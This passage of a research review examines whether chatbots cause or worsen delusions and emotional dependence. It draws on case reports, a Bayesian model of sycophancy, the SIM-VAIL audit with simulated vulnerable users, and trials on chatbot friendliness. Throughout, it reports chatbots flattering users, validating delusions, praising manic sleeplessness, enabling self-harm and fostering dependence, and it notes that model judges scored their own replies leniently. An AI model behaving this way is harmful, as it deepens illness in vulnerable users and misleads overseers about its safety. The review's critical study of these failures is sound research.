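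In other cases, the chatbot was one of several possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to drugs. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had exchanged thousands of messages with it over three months, but she also arrived at hospital with a fever, confusion and total insomnia, and doctors had to investigate physical causes.

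Pierre and colleagues (2025) published the first clinical case of psychosis that began during chatbot use. According to *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), the patient relapsed when she started using the chatbot again after stopping her antipsychotic medication. A relapse after returning to a suspected cause is usually good evidence that it caused the illness, but the evidence is weaker here because stopping the medication could also have caused the relapse.

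### How agreement alone could entrench a false belief

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether flattery could mislead someone who reasons perfectly. The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she voices one of them, and she is more likely to voice a claim the more she believes it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and tells her about one. She assumes the chatbot picked it at random and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence.

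If it does pick at random, she hears misleading evidence 40% of the time and usually ends up believing the truth. Now suppose that the chatbot never lies but always picks the evidence that best supports what she just said. When she voices the false claim, it can find misleading evidence unless both pieces support the truth, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. She therefore hears misleading evidence 64% of the time. When she voices the true claim, she hears it only when both pieces are misleading, which is 16% of the time. If q is her confidence in the false claim, her overall chance of hearing misleading evidence is

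0.64q + 0.16(1 − q).

This passes one half when q is about 0.71. Beyond that point the conversation tends to push her further from the truth, even though everything the chatbot tells her is accurate. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more pieces of evidence that support it than pieces that support the truth.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The simulated user became 99% sure of a false claim significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot flattered her in 10% of its replies. Warning her that the chatbot might be sycophantic lowered the risk but didn't remove it. When the chatbot was free to make things up, a warned user was safer if it flattered her almost constantly than if it did so about half the time, because constant flattery was easier to detect.

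The model shows that a chatbot's agreement can mislead a user who is neither foolish nor ill. But the user in the model gets evidence only from the chatbot, which makes her more isolated than most real users. She would also change her mind if she saw enough contrary evidence, so by the clinical definition she is mistaken, not deluded. The model therefore explains how people form false beliefs better than it explains why some people can't give them up.

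### Do chatbots cause delusions, worsen them or supply their content?

People have worked new technology into their delusions for at least a century. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Later patients believed they were receiving messages from radios and televisions. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, see chatbots as a continuation of this pattern. On the strictest version of this view, a man who believes that ChatGPT is a god would have been just as ill without it, and would have heard God on the radio instead.

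Carlbring and Andersson don't go that far, but they consider sycophancy hazardous because clinicians treat delusions with a mix of support and gentle challenge and should never play along with them. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can also reply to the person using it. Augustin and colleagues offer the working hypothesis that people have moved from having delusions about technology to building delusions with it.

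More researchers argue that chatbots worsen delusions in people who are already ill or vulnerable. Østergaard thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, though he accepts that his study doesn't prove causation. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, write that chatbots appear to amplify psychotic thinking. The Danish records, several of the case reports and the analysis by Mehta and colleagues fit this view. But *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that case reports of this kind can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

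Chatbots seem likely to have made some people's delusions worse, because in the logs they repeatedly do what clinicians avoid, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails too, so a more honest chatbot might have helped these users less than one would hope.

The main evidence for the claim that chatbots can make a healthy person delusional is cases of people with no known history of mental illness. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe. But he was also taking ketamine, which can cause psychotic symptoms, and he took more of it on the chatbot's advice. Augustin and colleagues cite the case of a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot.

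As with suicides, some chatbot users would have a first psychotic episode even if chatbots were harmless. A 2019 meta-analysis by Jongsma and colleagues found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would develop a psychotic disorder each year.

The line between causing an illness and worsening one is also not always clear. The University of Michigan's Depression Center cites the head of the university's psychiatry department as saying that psychosis often starts when a trigger, such as a strong drug or a breakup, affects someone with an underlying vulnerability. Weeks of flattering conversation and lost sleep could plausibly be such a trigger. If so, a vulnerable person might have stayed well for life without the chatbot, even though most people could have the same conversations safely.

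Østergaard wants clinicians to ask their patients about chatbot use, which could help people already in treatment. But if chatbots can trigger a first episode, some of the people at risk may have no psychiatrist to ask them about it. Their protection would then depend more on how the chatbot replies and on whether family or friends notice that something is wrong.

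## Simulated patients: nine chatbots tested against five mental vulnerabilities

Donated chat logs record finished conversations, so researchers can't see how the user would have reacted to better replies. When Moore and colleagues gave newer models excerpts from real logs, the user's next message stayed the same whatever the model wrote. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead used simulated users, which can respond to each reply. Their method, SIM-VAIL, let them test nine chatbots under the same conditions.

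### Thirty users and 810 conversations

Three psychiatrists on the team wrote instructions for 30 simulated users. Each user has one of five vulnerabilities:

- depression
- psychosis
- mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy with little sleep and impulsive decisions
- obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people try to quiet unwanted thoughts with rituals such as checking
- insecure attachment, a strong fear of abandonment that is not itself a diagnosis

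Each user also has one of six aims. They may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance that lets them avoid something, become their main emotional support, agree that their symptoms are minor, or praise an extreme state of mind. Five vulnerabilities and six aims make 30 combinations.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all 30 users. Each user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. The chatbots were Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the model playing the user decided that the chatbot had failed. That model was instructed to steer towards a failure, but not to ask for methods of self-harm or for help with violence or crime, so a chatbot couldn't do well just by blocking forbidden requests.

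Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each finished conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 mental-health scales. One scale rates how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was overall, and another rates the therapeutic quality of its replies. The rest cover specific problems, such as reinforcing distorted beliefs, enabling self-harm or encouraging dependence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each turn separately.

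### How kind replies can feed a symptom

One of the 30 simulated users is in a manic state and wants praise for it. The model's instructions are to present sleeplessness and impulsive risks as signs of genius, and rest and caution as things for ordinary people.

Suppose this user writes that she has slept three hours a night all week and has never worked so well, and the chatbot congratulates her. A friend might do the same for a healthy person finishing a big project, but sleeping very little is a symptom of mania and can also make it worse. Encouraged, she stays up again, and the next day she says she is leaving her job and putting her savings into the project. If the chatbot praises her courage, she has even less reason to stop. A safety filter might not block any of these replies. A safer chatbot could respond warmly to her pleasure in the work while asking about her sleep and suggesting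 that she talk to her doctor before deciding anything.

Weilnhammer and colleagues call this pattern a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop". The chatbot's replies seem supportive, but they repeatedly reinforce the psychological process behind the user's vulnerability, so the conversation becomes more harmful as it goes on. The table combines their results with examples from a set of slides, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026).

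| Vulnerability | How a supportive reply could make things worse | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | Agreeing with a suspicion makes the user more certain of it | Highest |
| Mania | Enthusiasm for sleepless ambition encourages bigger plans | Highest |
| Depression | Calling withdrawal understandable makes it easier to keep withdrawing | Intermediate |
| Insecure attachment | Strong emotional reassurance deepens dependence | Intermediate |
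| OCD | Reassurance brings brief relief, which keeps the compulsion going | Lowest |

Support isn't always a mistake. In the study's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer pointed out that good therapy for psychosis relies on validating the patient's feelings. A therapist can accept that a man is frightened without agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him. The reviewer also noted that most people would reassure a friend with OCD, because they don't know that reassurance can maintain the problem. The researchers replied that companies should hold chatbots to a higher standard than untrained people, since chatbots are available to millions of users at any hour and can seem authoritative.

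### Which users and chatbots had the worst results

The chatbots' behavior depended on the user's aim as well as the vulnerability. Chatbots behaved worst when users wanted praise for extreme states, emotional dependence or permission for risky actions, and best when users wanted reassurance. Some combinations of vulnerability and aim led to worse replies than either alone would suggest. Users with OCD generally got fairly safe replies, but not when they wanted to rely on the chatbot or asked for help making their rituals more efficient. Chatbots did more to enable self-harm when depressed users described their suffering as a sign of depth.

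Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02 out of 10, close to the minimum possible. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, but Grok 4 was worse than Grok 3.

In 518 of the 810 conversations, or 64%, the chatbot wrote a reply that scored at least 7 and the conversation then continued. This happened in only two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 conversations, but in about 72% of those with the other eight chatbots. These rates are high partly because the simulated users were trying to provoke such replies. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against treating the results as estimates of how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use.

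The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims. The chatbots scored significantly lower for concerning behaviour with these users, so the researchers concluded that the risks were specific to vulnerable users. But the healthy users also had milder problems. One might play down a week of poor sleep, while the manic user dismissed warnings from friends and clinicians. A chatbot could agree equally readily with both and get a bad score only for agreeing with the manic user. The comparison therefore supports the idea that the same agreement is more dangerous for some people, but it doesn't show that chatbots agree more readily with vulnerable users.

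### Results for later models

The newest chatbot in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and the companies have released many models since. Tests of later models show progress, but not on every measure. Using real users' chat histories, Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% for the original chatbots. But Claude Opus 4.7 acted out a personal relationship, for instance by expressing romantic interest, more often (27.0%) than the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). More step-by-step reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4.

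The company mpathic tested six models with 300 clinician-designed role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 again had the best score for safety and helpfulness, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2. The models generally handled explicit statements about suicide better than ambiguous ones. The company's tests on eating disorders included indirect signs that looked like ordinary dieting, discipline or fitness, much like the questions from CCDH's invented teenager Sophie.

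### Did the conversations really form a loop?

In SIM-VAIL, replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some conversations went wrong after the first turn, some deteriorated gradually, and others recovered. Stopping conversations early doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. When the researchers continued the shorter ones to ten turns, the average score rose by only 0.23 points.

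A rise over time doesn't prove a loop. The model playing the user had instructions to keep pushing, so its later messages may have been harder to answer safely. One of the journal's reviewers also suggested that the chatbots might have got worse regardless of what the user wrote.

The researchers then ran two experiments that required rewinding a conversation and changing one message, which would be impossible with real people. Both started from the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7. In one experiment, the researchers made the user's preceding message calmer and generated the chatbot's reply again. The new replies were much less concerning than replies to the original messages, so the chatbots were reacting to what the user wrote.

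In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in an unchanged version of the conversation, and its reply five turns later scored 0.42 points lower, according to the *Peer Review File*. One early correction therefore helped for several turns, but the improvement was modest on a ten-point scale.

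A loop also requires the chatbot to influence the user, and the evidence for that is weaker. Simulated users pushed slightly less after a safer reply, but they still had instructions to pursue their aim, which the researchers acknowledge makes the users' behaviour hard to interpret. The real chat logs analysed by Mehta and colleagues are more relevant, because delusional messages from a chatbot helped to predict later ones from the user.

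### How far to trust the scores

To check the model judge, the researchers asked 27 doctors to rate single exchanges from the conversations. The doctors' ratings of concerning behaviour correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41.

There are a little too few data to establish the researchers' conclusion that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement. Only 104 exchanges had ratings from two doctors, so the true correlation between doctors' ratings could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.56, which includes 0.49.

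The low agreement between doctors also limits how closely any judge's scores can match a single doctor's. If the doctors' errors are independent, a judge that perfectly captured their shared view would correlate with a single doctor at only √0.41, or about 0.64. The model's correlation with the shared view would then be about 0.49 / 0.64, or 0.77. This is good enough to compare groups of conversations, but many individual scores will still be wrong.

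The doctors may also have lacked the relevant expertise. Most didn't disclose a specialty, and none of those who did named psychiatry. Weilnhammer, who is a psychiatrist, scored a third of the full conversations and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did, at 0.73 on a stricter measure. But he wasn't an independent rater, because he had built the system and helped write the simulated users' instructions.

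Another concern is that Anthropic's models played the users, judged the conversations and got the best result. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and judge. Its score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02. That comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5's score came from the original test with Anthropic's models. But when GPT-5.2 scored all 810 conversations, its scores correlated closely with Claude Opus 4.5's, and the two judges showed no overall tendency to favour their own company's chatbots.

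Models tended to be lenient when they judged their own replies. Grok 4 scored itself 1.76 points lower for concerning behaviour than three other judges did, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.3 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.21 points lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own individual turns, although the paper states that its main judges were not among the tested chatbots. That statement is true of the scores for whole conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias was too small to explain its lead.

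Several of the researchers have ties to AI companies. The senior author, Matthew Nour, works for Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft stock, and Weilnhammer is a paid consultant to Microsoft AI. The company also paid for the doctors' ratings. The study did not test Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot. The UK AI Security Institute funded the simulations, and two of the researchers work there. The researchers have published the conversations, scores and code, so people without these ties can check the results.

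### Can simulated users stand in for patients?

Tests with simulated users put no patient at risk, and researchers can repeat them whenever a company releases a new model. Clinicians often find simulated patients convincing. The 27 doctors gave the simulated messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism, though they knew that a model had written them. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people with experience or knowledge of treating addiction also rated simulated patients with addictions as realistic. Those patients closely matched their assigned characteristics, such as the severity of their alcohol use disorder, but this mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. A message can also sound natural even if the simulated patients, as a group, are nothing like the real population.

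*The Average Patient* (2026) found this problem. Its researchers asked 17 models to fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. A real patient might reach 18 by scoring 3 on six symptoms and 0 on the other three, whereas a simulated patient is more likely to score about 2 on all nine.

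Across the questionnaires, simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. The models also exaggerated severity. When told they had moderate depression, they scored a median of 17, above the moderate range of 10 to 14.

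The models were even less realistic than people who were pretending. In one experiment, students without an injury feigned one for money and answered questions about trauma symptoms. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total score. The models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often.

*The Average Patient* found the problem in every model it tested, including in simulated interviews, but it did not test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played the users in SIM-VAIL. If Claude has the same problem, SIM-VAIL's users probably resemble textbook cases. This could make the chatbots look safer than they are, because mania is easier to recognise in a user with every symptom than in one who just seems cheerful and busy. The instructions to provoke failures have the opposite effect, since few real users set out to get a bad reply, but nobody knows which effect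 is larger.

SIM-VAIL found similar scores when the same combination of user and chatbot was repeated, which its researchers take as a sign of reliability. But if the simulated users hardly differed between repeats, similar scores would be likely even if real patients with the same condition got very different replies.

The test conditions were artificial in other ways too. The researchers used the API instead of the apps, so the chatbots had no memory of past chats. The conversations lasted only ten turns, whereas some real logs of delusional users contain thousands of messages. Most importantly, the researchers measured only what the chatbots wrote, not changes in anyone's mania or depression. They say in their slides that research still has to establish whether these patterns drive harm in real users.

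More varied simulated users would help, but only if they vary in the right ways. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this by giving each simulated patient a map of how thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. For example, anxiety might stop a patient from talking about personal problems, leaving them more isolated and so more anxious. Some links stay hidden until the conversation brings them out. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and, on average, rated them more authentic than those from earlier systems. The patients' behaviour also varied more between conversations.

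That still doesn't show that they vary as real patients do. *The Average Patient* added random variation until its simulated patients differed as much as real people, but their symptoms then no longer occurred together in realistic combinations. Giving the model a real person's pattern of symptoms worked better, restoring between half and two-thirds of the missing variation in interviews. Making the same change to SIM-VAIL would show whether its ranking of chatbots stays the same when the patients are less typical.

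## Emotional dependence in trials and long-term studies

Researchers need to follow real users for weeks or months to find out whether people miss a chatbot when it is gone, because simulated patients can't show this. Several recent studies have done this with adults. They found that chatbots had little or no measurable effect on the average participant's wellbeing, but friendlier chatbots made people sadder to stop using them.

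### Heavy use, attachment and harm

Counting hours of use can flag heavy users who feel no attachment to a chatbot and miss lighter users who are being harmed. A novelist who drafts with a chatbot for three hours a day may feel nothing for it. A widow who chats with one for ten minutes each night may be attached to it and better off for it. A student who stops answering her friends because the chatbot is easier company is coming to harm, even if she uses it far less than the novelist does.

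In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured four outcomes separately. Their scale for emotional dependence runs from 1 to 5 and covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. A second scale covers problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. They measured loneliness separately from contact with family and friends because people can feel lonely in company.

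*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika to distinguish dependence from harm. It defines emotional overreliance as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's independence, and relational harm as the bad consequences of the relationship. Behaviour related to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, appeared in 63.2% of conversations but only 9.8% of users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of conversations.

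Those percentages correspond to 72 conversations with overreliance and 12 with harm, so at least 60 contained overreliance without visible harm. The real gap may be smaller, because a transcript shows harm only when the user writes about it, and someone who is losing sleep over a chatbot may never mention it.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

Fang and colleagues, a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also randomly assigned the topic. Some participants got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

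The researchers have published two quite different summaries of the results. In March 2025, they reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that these advantages faded at high levels of use. They also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The abstract of the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that a voice chatbot relieves loneliness is relying on the older version.

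The first analysis had a weakness that could have produced such effects by itself. It compared people who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time, but the version they were given affected how long they used it. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Suppose a pleasant voice keeps even sociable people talking for ten minutes, while only lonely people type for that long. Among ten-minute users, the voice group would then include both sociable and lonely people, while the text group would include only lonely people. Voice would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this removes only part of the problem.

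The trial found no significant effect, but it could have missed a slight difference in safety between the versions. With about 327 people using each one, it had a good chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or about 0.17 points on the four-point loneliness scale. Adjusting for starting scores would let it detect somewhat smaller differences.

In both versions, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. But this result doesn't come from random assignment, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. A participant whose marriage breaks up in the second week, for example, will probably end the month lonelier, see fewer of the couple's friends and spend more evenings with the chatbot. Even though the chatbot caused none of this, he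 would look much the same in the data as someone whom heavy use had made lonely.

The random assignment provides weak evidence against a strong effect of extra use. The engaging voice led people to talk for nearly two minutes a day longer than text did, without measurably worse results, but that is a small difference in use. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial didn't test the effects of talking to a chatbot all evening.

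Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially drawn to it, tended to score higher for dependence and problematic use. In the first version, people with a stronger general tendency to become emotionally attached also ended up lonelier. These traits might help identify people at risk, but they were not randomly assigned either, and people may feel drawn to a chatbot because they already depend on it.

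Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 after a week of use, where 1 is the minimum. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had helped or something else had changed, such as the season.

### Turning a chatbot's friendliness up and down

Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, changed the chatbot's friendliness much more precisely. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before choosing each word. The researchers assembled thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and personal, the other cool and formal. They then trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the warm replies more likely when they added it to the activations at one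 layer, and the cool replies more likely when they subtracted it:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets how friendly the model is, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (its usual behavior) to 1 (friendliest). A friendly version jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences and tries to get closer to the user.

The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be friendly, because a participant might have told an instructed model to stop. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of friendliness, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

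However, steering made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. As the researchers raised the steering setting from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the main trial, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Some of the effects attributed to friendliness may therefore be due to sycophancy.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of the dial's five settings. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or government policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

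| Participants' rating | Friendly versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 |

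The 6.04-point difference is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, because participants were randomly assigned to a version. The measure is limited, though, because each week participants rated their agreement with only one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". A friendly chatbot made people somewhat sadder to stop, but average scores were in the 40s, so the typical user was not distraught.

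Most of these effects peaked at a friendliness setting of 0.5 and were weaker at 1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were getting friendlier. The median model from 2025 was about as friendly as the chatbot at a setting of 0.28. If that comparison holds, general-purpose chatbots are already fairly close to the level that creates the most attachment, and a company could reach it without setting out to build a companion.

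### Wanting more, liking less

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to have it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave a cigarette he barely enjoys. Kirk and colleagues tested whether wanting and liking could also diverge as people use a chatbot.

In the first session, participants found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. Sadness at stopping rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and a little faster for friendlier ones, even as people felt less and less understood. The researchers describe this pattern as wanting outlasting liking. It also gives companies a reason not to train chatbots only on users' first impressions, which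 overstate how much people will enjoy a friendly chatbot a month later.

The rise in sadness came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access for good. In earlier weeks, they knew the chatbot would be back on Monday. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the prospect of a permanent loss rather than growing attachment. This doesn't undermine the comparison between friendly and cold versions, since everyone lost access at the same time.

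At the end of the study, the researchers also let participants either leave or spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, which implies that roughly 28% of the single-conversation group said goodbye, so many people are evidently polite even to a new chatbot. The researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random, so the difference between them is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each study. Overall, people with friendly versions were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones.

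Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. If liking and wanting each rose or fell at random, a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance, so the figure does not show that nearly a quarter of users become dependent.

The difference between the assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. The difference was one in 11 between people who had emotional conversations with a friendly version and people who had political conversations with a cold one. These are early warning signs from a questionnaire, and nobody diagnosed the participants with a disorder.

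After a month, friendliness had made no detectable difference to emotional health (anxiety, depression and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a narrow margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

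These randomised comparisons are between kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation, so they don't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. To estimate that, the researchers had to use people who had only one conversation as the comparison group. A month of emotional conversations left people about as well off as a single conversation did, while a month of political conversations seemed to leave them slightly better off. Emotional conversations might have taken up time people could have spent on something more useful, but the two studies recruited their participants separately, so differences between the participants might also explain the result.

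### A year on Character.AI

Four weeks may be too short for a chatbot to change someone's social life. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked users how much the chatbot was part of their daily lives, whether they used it for companionship, how much they told it about themselves, and how satisfied, lonely and supported they felt.

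People who had used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later, after accounting for how much they had done so before. That fits the "relational drift" described in the JCOTS report. But 108 of the 439 people had stopped using the app.

Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, but there were small indirect links. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so at the end, and intensive users at the end had slightly lower wellbeing. Through this indirect link, someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing. The indirect links for companionship and confiding were about 0.02.

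Zhang and colleagues suspected that time with the chatbot was replacing time with people. At the second survey, an increase of one standard deviation in intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. An increase of one standard deviation in that time went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. The indirect link is the product of the two:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The abstract overstates the result when it says that lower in-person interaction "mainly" explained the links with wellbeing. After the researchers accounted for time with others, the remaining link between intensity and wellbeing was −0.06, three times as large as the part explained by time with others. The remaining link wasn't statistically significant, so its true size is uncertain, but this doesn't show that it is zero.

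The order of events is also unclear. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing. A user who became depressed might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to Character.AI. Her answers would fit the theory that the app displaced her friends, even though her depression came first.

Drop-out makes the results harder to generalise. The researchers lost 62.9% of the original group, mostly because people had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Those who came back had been less happy at the start and had used the app less intensively. A statistical correction can adjust for differences like these, but it can't account for reasons for dropping out that the researchers didn't measure. Some people may have become too absorbed in the app to bother with surveys, and others may have felt better and lost interest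 in both the app and the surveys.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Some studies find that chatbots do relieve loneliness. Zhang and colleagues cite several, including short-term work by De Freitas and colleagues (2026), and PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports such a result for Replika. These findings are compatible with the null results above if people feel better after each conversation but the relief doesn't last. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt a little better straight after talking to a friendly chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but the advantage shrank over the month.

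To test for a lasting effect, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. Of these, 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after the first and second weeks, but not after the third.

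People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships. But they scored no differently on a separate scale of social health. They may have noticed a benefit that the scale missed, or people who like a chatbot may simply rate it favorably.

With 78 people using Replika and 77 playing games, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. That would be a large benefit for a free app, so the trial could have missed a smaller but worthwhile one. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which helped protect their privacy but may have prevented the conversations that bring people closest to a companion.

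Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) compared a highly supportive chatbot with a human stranger. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that participants who texted a randomly chosen peer every day became less lonely over time, and that the peer worked better than the chatbot. Brief conversations with chatbots do bring immediate benefits, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A lonely person may not have a stranger to text at three in the morning, so a chatbot could still be the best option then. But the result is a good reason for a university or a health service to try introducing lonely people to one another before buying them a chatbot.

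Long-term studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may have made them lonelier. If so, both explanations for the loneliness of young AI users in the Gallup survey could be partly right. But participants chose for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so the evidence that chatbot use increased their loneliness is weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

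Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared what people wrote on the discussion site Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted about Replika. They matched these users with similar people who had posted about general-purpose chatbots, about voice assistants or not about AI at all. The Replika users' posts came to contain more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the other groups' posts, but also more about other people and more expressions of grief.

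The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. Suppose the share of posts about loneliness rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among the others. The method would attribute two of the three percentage points to Replika. That is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika. People who turn to Replika because a relationship is ending would probably have written more about loneliness anyway. The phrases the researchers used to find active users included "my Replika", and someone who posts that is likely to be more attached to Replika than most people who download the app.

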